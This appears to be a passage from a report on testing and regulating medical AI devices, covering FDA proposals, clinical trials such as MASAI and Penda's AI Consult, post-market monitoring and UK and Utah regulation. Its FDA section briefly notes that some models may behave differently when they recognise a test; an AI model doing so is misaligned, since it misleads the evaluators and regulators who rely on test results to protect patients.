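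Evaluation would then have two stages. The first is benchmarking, in which the company tests the finished product on large sets of standard cases, without patients. Innolitics lists ten abilities that the FDA might examine, including recognising an emergency, staying within the intended purpose, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when somebody rephrases a question. A chatbot would fail if it sent too few people to the emergency department or if it sent everyone. Public benchmarks have their own leakage problem, because the questions and answers may have been in the underlying model's training data. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

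The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks whether good benchmark results carry over to real use. The FDA describes five approaches, in increasing order of rigour:

- running the device on records of real patients
- "shadow deployment", in which the device works on live cases but clinicians do not see its output
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- expert review of the device's output on real cases
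- a prospective clinical study, which might be randomised

A company would not always need the last of these. For questions without a single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician". The choice matters because a device could match the median clinician and still fall well short of the panel.

Many generative devices will use a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company built. The device maker may know little about how that model works or what data it was trained on. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily submit confidential "master files" on topics such as training data, known failures in healthcare and how they announce updates. Device makers could then refer to a file without seeing its contents. MedTech Dive compares this with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel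 capsule can show its recipe to the FDA but not to the drug company that buys the capsules. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective. Since the files would be voluntary, developers with unflattering information would have the least reason to submit them.

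The FDA may already have some experience with such products, depending on the definition. In September 2026, MedTech Dive quoted a government spokesperson as saying that the agency had not authorised any generative AI device. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, says that an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025 uses a language model under clinicians' supervision. It also says that the product's clinical decisions come from a fixed protocol, which may be why the government does not count it as generative AI.

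### Objections to the discussion paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complains mainly that companies could not tell where their products belong on the two axes. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries between risk levels would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries rather than the risks. This criticism is fair, because the framework is meant to determine how much evidence a company needs. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, also notes that the FDA does not explain how much testing each level would require or how the levels relate to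 the existing device classes.

The Chamber also opposes treating tools for patients as riskier by default. It argues that risk depends on whether a qualified person checks the output before anyone acts on it. This criterion works for a tool that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment, but less well for one that wrongly tells a patient with chest pain to stay at home, because then no clinician sees the case.

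The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", preferring tests of specific tasks to any suggestion that software has general, human-like competence. Evidence from exams partly supports this caution. A doctor's exam result predicts more than knowledge of the answers because the doctor has also spent years with patients, which a high-scoring chatbot has not. But the FDA's proposal already ties the tests to a device's intended use and adds clinical confirmation, so the disagreement may be partly about wording.

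Lenz's more basic criticism is that the FDA discusses how to test generative devices without explaining how a company should decide what counts as a pass. She also doubts the paper's suggestion that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar trade, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. Innolitics strongly favours the trade because a study before sale tests only one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company. Patients who use the device before monitoring detects a fault would bear the risk.

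*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is convincing for tests before sale, because the developer controls the product's configuration and, unlike a small hospital, can run thousands of benchmark cases. But a developer cannot easily see when a hospital's staff start using a tool for patients it was never tested on, so hospitals would have to keep some responsibility for how they use it.

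## Prospective studies and clinical trials

A test on archived images does not assess how radiologists interpret the AI system's marks or how hospitals act on them. A prospective study enrols patients after it begins and can follow their outcomes. Its results are often less favourable than those from archived images.

### Why an accurate tool may not help patients

Clinicians may ignore an AI tool. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 studies, describes software that identified 4.6 times more missing diagnoses than standard care, but clinicians accepted only 22.1% of its alerts. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, some doctors could see a model's estimate of a patient's risk of losing a transplanted kidney within a year. The aim was for more patients to discuss their options if the transplant failed.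 Fourteen of the 36 patients whose doctors had the model reported such a conversation, compared with 16 of the 40 other patients. User feedback suggested that few clinicians had adopted the tool.

Clinicians may also trust a tool too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms (breast X-rays) after seeing grades that they believed came from AI. When the suggested grade was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than real software would be, so the experiment demonstrates the effect but does not measure its size in a clinic.

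An AI's failure to mark an abnormality can also mislead readers, as NICE's committee feared for chest X-rays. In another small experiment in the same review, ten NHS breast-screening readers looked at cancers that the AI had missed. Their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Even when clinicians believe a correct alert, they may have no useful way to respond. In Woznitza and colleagues' trial, faster X-ray reports did not shorten patients' wait for a CT scan. In a trial with 20,707 cancer patients at Dana-Farber, an American cancer centre, software read doctors' notes to detect when a cancer had progressed, then alerted the oncologist to drug trials that matched the tumour's genetics. *From matching to facilitation* reports that the alerts were correct and reached the right doctors, but patients were no more likely to join a drug trial.

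### From silent running to a randomised trial

Developers can look for these problems in stages, exposing more patients to the tool as they learn more about it.

| Stage | Who sees the output | What it adds | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody treating the patient | Accuracy on current patients and the hospital's own data | How clinicians respond |
| Small supervised study | A few clinicians, with somebody checking | Delays, misuse and common harms | Whether patients do better than they would have without the tool |
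| Randomised trial | Clinicians or patients chosen by chance | The tool's effect on care and outcomes | Rare harms, other hospitals and later versions |

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, worked through most of these stages with AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff reviewed 100 random cases from the first version and found no harmful advice. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful advice could still have been about 3%. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so a 3% rate could mean 30 harmful suggestions a day if every visit used the tool.

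Penda then gave a redesigned version to half its clinicians and ran it silently for the others. Staff who sat in on visits found that heavy simultaneous use had slowed the software and delayed its advice, which testing before the launch had not revealed. In the first weeks, clinicians who could see red alerts left them unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who could not see them. After Penda fixed the software and coached its staff, the share fell to 20% in the group with alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other.

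Running an AI system silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, can put researchers in a difficult position. In one study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died in the group without alerts, and the software had logged several red alerts for this patient. Hospitals should therefore decide in advance whether someone will review urgent silent alerts, even though acting on them would weaken the comparison between groups.

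Randomised trials also help separate the effect of an AI tool from other changes a hospital makes at the same time. Woznitza and colleagues cite an evaluation in Scotland in which the average time to treatment for lung cancer fell from 58 to 51 days after a hospital installed X-ray AI. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the process, so nobody could tell how much the AI had contributed. The invented X-ray company's six-month study has the same weakness. If the tool is assigned at random, other changes should affect the groups with and without it about equally.

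Researchers can randomise patients, days, clinicians or whole hospitals. Randomising patients usually gives the most information per patient, but clinicians may apply what they learn from the tool to patients in the control group. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, apparently because they had learned to avoid common mistakes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues therefore randomised clinicians in a later trial of the same tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026).

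This is a cluster trial, meaning that researchers randomise groups of patients together. It needs more patients because those who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. With *m* patients per clinician and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

The Kenyan trial planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.006 between outcomes of patients seen by the same clinician. Its target of 9,000 patients was therefore equivalent to about 6,000 patients randomised individually.

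Clinicians know whether they have the tool, and this can affect the results. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, a review of trials of AI-based health tools, found that 64.3% were open-label, meaning that both staff and participants knew who was using the AI. Researchers can reduce this effect by hiding the allocation from the people who judge the outcomes, as Agweyu and colleagues did.

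### Reporting guidelines

Three guidelines list what researchers should report about such studies. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies in live care. Its items include how users interacted with the tool and whether the developers changed it during the study. SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers reports of finished trials. Both trial guidelines include items on the software version, the inputs it needs, the skills its users need and how the researchers analyse its errors.

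These guidelines help readers find a trial's weaknesses, but they do not set a standard of quality. A report could satisfy every item and still describe a trial that was too small or measured the wrong outcome. Agweyu and colleagues, who followed CONSORT-AI, name the model release and its settings, and disclose that a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool.

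### The MASAI trial of breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial is among the largest randomised trials of medical AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

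Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and later excluded 19. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

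| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial tested the scores, the reading rule and the marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

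The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If single reading had caused radiologists to miss dangerous tumours more often, many of those tumours would have appeared as interval cancers.

Because the AI saved so much work, the researchers only needed to show that it did not increase interval cancers by much. MASAI was therefore a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers set a margin beforehand for the largest worsening they will accept. The margin in MASAI was 20%. The standard group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so a 20% increase would mean 2.11 per 1,000, or about 35 more per 100,000 women.

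The observed ratio was 1.55/1.76, or 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI passed because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20, but it would have failed with a margin of 15% instead of 20%. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI reduces them. The choice of margin is partly a value judgement about how many additional interval cancers would be acceptable in return for fewer readings.

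Running a non-inferiority trial carelessly can make it easier for a tool to pass. If the Swedish radiologists had ignored the software and read every examination twice, the two groups would have had similar results whatever the software's quality. The large drop in readings shows that they did not do this.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but judging by the rates, that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so were probably cancers that standard reading would have found at a later round. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms. Overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity, which in this trial is the share of all known cancers found at screening. It's reassuring that 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, but invasive cancers can be overdiagnosed too.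 Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is much better evidence than an accuracy test because it measured what radiologists did with the software, then followed the women for two years to find cancers that had been missed. It supports using the same software and reading rule in a programme like Sweden's, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A hospital where only one radiologist reads each mammogram would have no second reading to eliminate.

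### Language models alone and with people

A language model may produce a whole diagnosis in confidently worded prose, which is harder to check than a spot that mammography software marks for a radiologist. People must also decide what information to enter before the model can respond.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to use either one of three language models or any source they liked. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, named conditions that might explain the symptoms and decided what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance.

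The models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. Participants often left out details the model needed and sometimes did not follow a correct suggestion.

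Part of this gap arises because the models received the full written description when working alone, which made their task easier. Patients at home have no such description, so the result for people using the models is more relevant to a company that sells a medical chatbot. The participants were not ill, and somebody in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully or less clearly.

Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors also gained little from AI. Fifty American physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test these explanations.

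Some studies have found both benefit and harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions with a model that was wrong on some questions. The invitation had not mentioned these errors. The physicians' accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when they should not have. Training may not prevent this. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and deliberate errors in a model's advice still made their reasoning worse. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

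These studies used models that developers have since replaced. A newer model might narrow the gap by asking better questions, but a higher exam score would not be evidence that it does, so researchers would have to test it with people again.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda's tool, AI Consult, works from the clinician's notes without a prompt. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without it. Using the written records, 108 physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool judged a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reported figures imply that roughly 35% of visits had a diagnostic error without the tool and 29% with it, while 57% had a treatment error without it and 49% with it.

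Patients' reports differed less between the groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those who had seen a clinician with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

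The reduction in errors warrants caution because clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a panel that sees only the notes may mistake better documentation for better care. Panel members who read the same case also often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis.

Agweyu and colleagues then tested the tool in a trial that randomised 103 clinicians at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a patient returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

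Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, 329 patients saw clinicians with the tool and only 24 saw clinicians without it. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, although a modest one remains possible.

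The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic for a tool whose advice clinicians may ignore, in clinics where most patients recover anyway. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, experts judged 92% of the advice to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision to follow or reject the advice justified in 28.4% of cases.

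Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 1,560 for the rate of such harm, and clustering makes the true limit somewhat higher. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe but acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

The trial also confirmed that records contained more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that researchers have to choose between outcomes they can clearly attribute to the model and outcomes that matter more to patients but have many other causes. Measuring modest effects of this tool on rare events such as hospitalisation would require more than 100,000 patients.

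*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* reviewed ten studies, and neither of the two trials that measured outcomes important to patients found a benefit. Sánchez describes a study of 900 people with diabetes in which software screened for eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. The software's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. These figures show that it can detect the disease in a clinic, but not that using it prevents sight loss.

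### Whether trials can keep up with the software

Many developers object that trials take years and that the version tested is obsolete by the time the results appear. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021, and its final results were published in January 2026. It tested version 1.7 of software that has since reached at least version 2.1. Woznitza and colleagues allowed no software updates during their trial. They calculated that detecting a ten-day improvement in time to diagnosis would require 265 lung cancers in each group, and therefore about 100,000 X-rays. A small company could hardly pay for a trial of that size.

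Trials do not have to be slow, although some delays are unavoidable. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their patients in 12 weeks by randomising clinicians and building the tool into records that the clinics already used. Publication took almost another year, but randomisation did not cause that delay. However, no design could have produced MASAI's interval-cancer result without two years of follow-up.

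A stepped-wedge trial suits hospitals that intend to install a tool anyway. They all start without it and switch to it at different times, in a random order. Sánchez describes such a trial at four stroke centres, where software that detected blocked arteries on brain scans, combined with group messaging, shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes. Because more of the data with the tool come from later months, researchers have to separate its effect from other improvements over the same period.

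Platform trials deal more directly with new versions, because several treatments share one control group and researchers can add or drop a treatment without starting again. The X-ray company could compare version 1 with ordinary reading and add version 2 six months later. For a fair comparison, version 2 should be compared only with control patients who enrolled after it was added. A platform trial requires a permanent organisation and steady funding, so a health service is better placed to run one than a single company.

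Evidence can also carry over from one version to the next if the result depended on something that did not change. In Woznitza and colleagues' trial, the AI probably failed to speed up diagnosis because of delays after the X-ray report, so a slightly more accurate version would be unlikely to change the result. There is usually less reason to carry over a positive result, because the new version has to preserve whatever produced the benefit.

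A test on archived images can help to show whether a trial's result applies to a newer version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of MASAI's software on the same Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. The two versions were almost equal for interval cancers, at 44.5% and 45.0%. Under MASAI's rule, two radiologists would therefore read more of the detectable cancers with the new version. It is therefore reasonable to expect the trial's result to hold, provided that the new version does not also give its highest score to many more healthy women, which would add to the workload.

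This reasoning is less secure for language models. Penda's designers made it easy to replace the underlying model, but a replacement may word its advice differently or raise more alerts, and clinicians may follow its wrong advice more often. Testing on archived data cannot show how clinicians will react. A short randomised comparison of the old and new models, using outcomes such as clinical errors, would be a sensible minimum before a clinic relies on the earlier trial as evidence for the new model.

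## Monitoring after release

An accuracy figure or trial result describes one version of the software, used by particular people on particular patients. If any of these changes, the result may no longer apply. The X-ray company might not notice, because the software would keep marking images as before. Device law therefore requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence after sale, a process called post-market surveillance.

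### How evidence expires

Drift is a change in a system's performance caused by changes in its inputs, users or setting. For example, a hospital might replace its X-ray machines with ones that produce sharper images than those the system was trained on, or local GPs might start referring patients with milder symptoms. Octopath, which looks for cancer on tissue slides, had a sensitivity of about 91% that varied noticeably from week to week. Its developers attributed the variation to changes in the patients.

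Octopath was one of seven products in the second phase of AI Airlock, a test programme run by the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. Some developers tested their products in several environments, including real clinical use, while others, including Octopath's developer, only worked through scenarios in workshops.

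TORTUS, one product in live use, listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. Its developer tested two safeguards. The first removed invented content and worked in both virtual tests and clinics. The second was meant to stop users from manipulating the software into going beyond its intended purpose. It worked well in virtual tests but had no significant effect in clinics, because clinicians were not trying to manipulate the software. About 39% of real notes showed signs of out-of-scope content without active safeguards, and 20% still did with them.

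Software updates are a reason to retest a product, but its maker does not control all of them. If the product relies on another company's language model, its behaviour can change in ways the maker cannot trace to a particular update.

Users' behaviour changes too. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use, or about 11 errors per 1,000 items, and workshop participants warned that clinicians check such reliable output less carefully over time. If a clinician at first catches 80% of those errors, about two remain in the records. If the same clinician later catches only 30%, about eight remain, even though the software is as accurate as before.

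### A monitoring scheme for the X-ray tool

The company and its hospitals first have to choose what to measure. The most informative measures take the longest to collect.

| Measure | Available after | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of X-rays that the tool marks | A day | A new scanner or a faulty update | Extra misses and extra false alarms that cancel out |
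| Radiologists' reading times and dismissed marks | A week | Less careful checking, or loss of trust | Whether the radiologists are right |
| Share of marked patients who have cancer | A few months | More false alarms | Cancers in unmarked images |
| Cancers diagnosed within a year of an unmarked X-ray | More than a year | Missed cancers | Slow-growing cancers and patients who move away |

The first measure is crude but quick. In the earlier example, the tool marked 1,080 of 10,000 X-rays, so it should mark about 108 in a batch of 1,000. With only chance variation, the count would usually fall between 89 and 127. If the count rises to 150 in the week after a hospital installs a new scanner, somebody should investigate without waiting to learn which patients have cancer.

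The company also has to allow for delayed ground truth, where the correct answer for an image becomes known long after the tool has analysed it. In the same example, the tool marks 90 of 100 cancers. Three months later, CT scans may have confirmed all 90, while only two of the ten missed cancers have caused enough symptoms for a diagnosis. Sensitivity then appears to be 90/92, or 98%, instead of 90%. The company should therefore follow every group of patients for the same period before calculating sensitivity, even though the result will then describe the tool as it was a year or more ago.

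Checking a cancer registry for later diagnoses takes longer than asking a second radiologist to check a sample of unmarked images, but it finds many more of the missed cancers. Only about one in 1,000 unmarked images contains a cancer, so a random sample of 500 would probably contain none.

Next, the company sets an alarm threshold. Suppose a hospital sees 25 lung cancers a quarter and the tool should find 90% of them. The hospital could start a review whenever the tool misses six or more in a quarter. A tool that still works as expected would trigger a false alarm in about 3% of quarters. But if sensitivity fell to 80%, the alarm would go off in only 38% of quarters, so the fall could easily go undetected for most of a year. Ten such hospitals could combine their figures and set the threshold at 36 misses out of 250 cancers. They would have about a 99% chance of detecting the same fall within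 one quarter, with false alarms in about 2% of quarters. They would still need to look at each hospital separately, because good results at nine could hide a failure at the tenth.

A threshold must also reflect what matters to patients. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 89.5% would be statistically significant with enough data, but it might not justify switching the tool off. When data are scarce, a dangerous drop could be mistaken for chance variation. The MHRA found this problem in several Airlock products. It was especially hard to solve for Eye2Gene, a tool for inherited eye diseases, because few patients have these diseases and genetic tests often cannot confirm the diagnosis.

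When an alarm goes off, a named person should have a deadline for finding the cause and the authority to suspend the tool. If an update caused the problem, the hospital can return to the previous version. This doesn't help if the patients or scanners have changed, since the old version would be analysing the same images. The hospital may then have to switch the tool off, and radiologists who have come to rely on it will need time or extra staff to read scans safely without it.

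### How acting on alerts distorts accuracy figures

Monitoring is harder when clinicians act on a prediction and so change the outcome. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 will deteriorate unless treated early. The model flags 80 of them and 120 other patients. In silent running, when clinicians don't see the alerts, the hospital would measure a sensitivity of 80%, and 40% of the alerts would be correct.

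The hospital then shows the alerts to its nurses, and early treatment prevents half of the 80 flagged deteriorations. The records now contain 60 deteriorations, 40 with an alert and 20 without. Measured sensitivity has fallen to 40/60, or 67%, and only 20% of the alerts seem correct. In general, if the true sensitivity is *s* and treatment prevents a proportion *t* of the flagged cases, then

measured sensitivity = *s*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *st*).

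If treatment always worked, measured sensitivity would be zero. A hospital that relied on this figure would switch off a model that had prevented 80 deteriorations. Retraining the model on these records could be worse, because it would be trained to classify patients whom nurses had rescued as never having been in danger.

Alerts can also make a tool look better than it is. If only the patients it flags have a CT scan, the slow-growing cancers found on those scans count as correct alerts, while similar cancers that it missed stay undetected.

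A hospital can avoid both distortions by hiding the alerts for a small, random share of patients and comparing outcomes, but those patients lose any benefit the alerts provide. It could instead record every treatment that followed an alert and estimate what would have happened without the treatment. No patient has to go without alerts, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how well the treatment works.

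### Incident reports and recalls

Manufacturers in the United States must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The study of 691 AI devices described earlier found 489 such reports about 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices had no reports.

Those 655 devices may not be safe. An incident enters the database only if someone notices the harm, connects it to the device and reports it. For example, one X-ray tool might contribute to 200 missed cancers a year. If staff connect 10% of them to the tool and report 10% of those, the database receives two reports. A safer tool might contribute to only 40 missed cancers, but if it is used in more attentive hospitals, where staff connect half of them to the tool and report half of those, it produces ten reports, five times as many. The public also usually does not know how many patients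 each device was used on, so the counts cannot be converted into rates.

ABHI, a British trade association for health technology companies, similarly argues that misleading software output, excessive trust and drift harm patients indirectly, so regulators need to monitor performance instead of waiting for "smoking gun" events. In a British consultation, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), healthcare professionals said that safety incidents go unreported, partly because of workload. Some did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in Britain report side effects of medicines, also covers medical devices.

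Incident reports are better evidence of how a device can fail than of how often it fails. One well-documented report that software put marks on the wrong patient's X-ray proves that the fault exists, and engineers can then look for it in every hospital that uses the software.

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault, because the company or the regulator has concluded that something needs correcting. Companies had recalled about 6% of devices in both this study and the study of 950 devices. The share will probably rise among devices that had only just gone on sale when the researchers counted. But a software recall often means only that the company installs a corrected version, and companies that look harder for faults may have more recalls. Gradual drift is unlikely to lead to a recall unless somebody is measuring performance.

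### Approving updates in advance

If the X-ray company finds that its tool misses too many cancers on a new type of scanner, it can retrain the model. A regulator may then have to reassess the device, and the worse version stays in use until that is done. A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid this delay. The regulator or notified body approves a description of future changes and the tests they must pass, and the company can then make those changes without a new assessment.

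The X-ray company's plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new scanners, but not to extend the tool to children. Each new version would have to find at least 90% of the cancers in a set of images the developers have never seen. It would then run silently at one hospital before the others received it. The company should compare each version with the one the regulator originally assessed, because small losses could otherwise add up, as they can along a chain of predicate devices. It also needs new test images from time to time, to avoid leakage from reusing a test set.

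NHS England worked out a plan for changes to the Airlock for Safe Summarisation, a language-model tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries. The plan covered the tool's prompts, reference data, underlying model and monitoring settings, and each kind of change had its own trigger, required evidence and human sign-off. Updates were judged on the same measures that the team tracked in daily use, such as the rate of invented content, and any version that failed a check was blocked. The MHRA concluded that having a second language model grade the summaries was not enough on its own, and that clinicians still had to check the grading.

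Regulators need more than a technical description of a change to decide whether it belongs in a plan. DeepX Health, which makes a tool for sorting skin lesions by urgency, explored whether a plan could gradually reduce the number of results that a clinician has to confirm. The model would stay the same, but the risk to patients could rise sharply because clinicians would check fewer of its results.

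Since December 2022, US law has allowed predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make specified changes to a device without a new submission for each one. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later. A plan must describe the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely effects on benefits and risks. In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft recommendations on monitoring AI devices throughout their lifecycle. The FDA can revise the draft, so companies should check its status before relying on it. The EU's AI Act also exempts changes from a new conformity assessment if the provider specified them in the original one.

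Britain had no formal rules on such plans during the Airlock tests. The government has since published draft regulations that would allow these plans, but only for products that an outside body assesses. Devices in the lowest-risk class, which their makers largely certify themselves, would not qualify.

### The UK Commission's recommendations

In September 2025, the MHRA set up an independent commission to advise it on regulating AI in healthcare. The commission received 761 responses to its call for evidence. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, 61% of respondents disagreed that current requirements for clinical evidence are sufficient, and 65% disagreed that those for post-market surveillance are. Across the main groups of respondents, the figures ranged from 57% to 65% for clinical evidence and from 61% to 68% for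 post-market surveillance.

These respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not represent the public or the health service, and an opinion that the evidence rules are inadequate does not prove that the rules have let unsafe products through. Still, only 20% of industry respondents considered the evidence requirements sufficient, which is notable because companies would bear most of the cost of stricter ones. 65% of industry respondents also called the current framework restrictive, so some may have wanted clearer requirements rather than tougher ones.

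The commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the main proposal, staged authorisation, to British learner drivers' L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new product under close supervision and strict limits. The product would receive fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and worked well in practice. The commission also wants monitoring throughout a product's working life and a public, searchable source of safety information, including incidents. HTN adds that manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and could be fined for breaking the rules.

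The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). This does not yet change what manufacturers have to prove. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government will "explore" staged authorisation and publish a full timetable by spring 2027. Draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices was due by December 2026. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) notes that the third phase of the Airlock will focus on post-market surveillance.

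Continuous monitoring also requires staff. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. A small hospital that buys ten AI products could need separate thresholds for each and someone to respond to every alarm.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in the US state of Utah already loosens supervision in stages. Since October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review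 the decisions afterwards, and beyond that they check only a weekly sample.

If the reviewers find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three gives them 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below about 3%. A system that made a serious error in 1% of cases would still have a 37% chance of making none in those 100. After 500 cases without a serious error, the limit falls to 0.6%, which would still allow up to 60 serious errors among the next 10,000 patients.

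These limits hold only if physicians recognise every error. If they recognise only half, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%. A physician who reviews the patient's answers and photographs may spot an unsuitable cream, but not an allergy that the patient forgot to mention or a rash that appears two weeks later. The company would have to contact patients after treatment to find problems like these.

The weekly samples would be slow to reveal a sudden deterioration. If an update raised the error rate to 2%, a physician who checked 20 cases a week would have a 33% chance of seeing an error in any given week, and would need eight weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Returning to full review after each major update would be safer than relying on the previous version's record.

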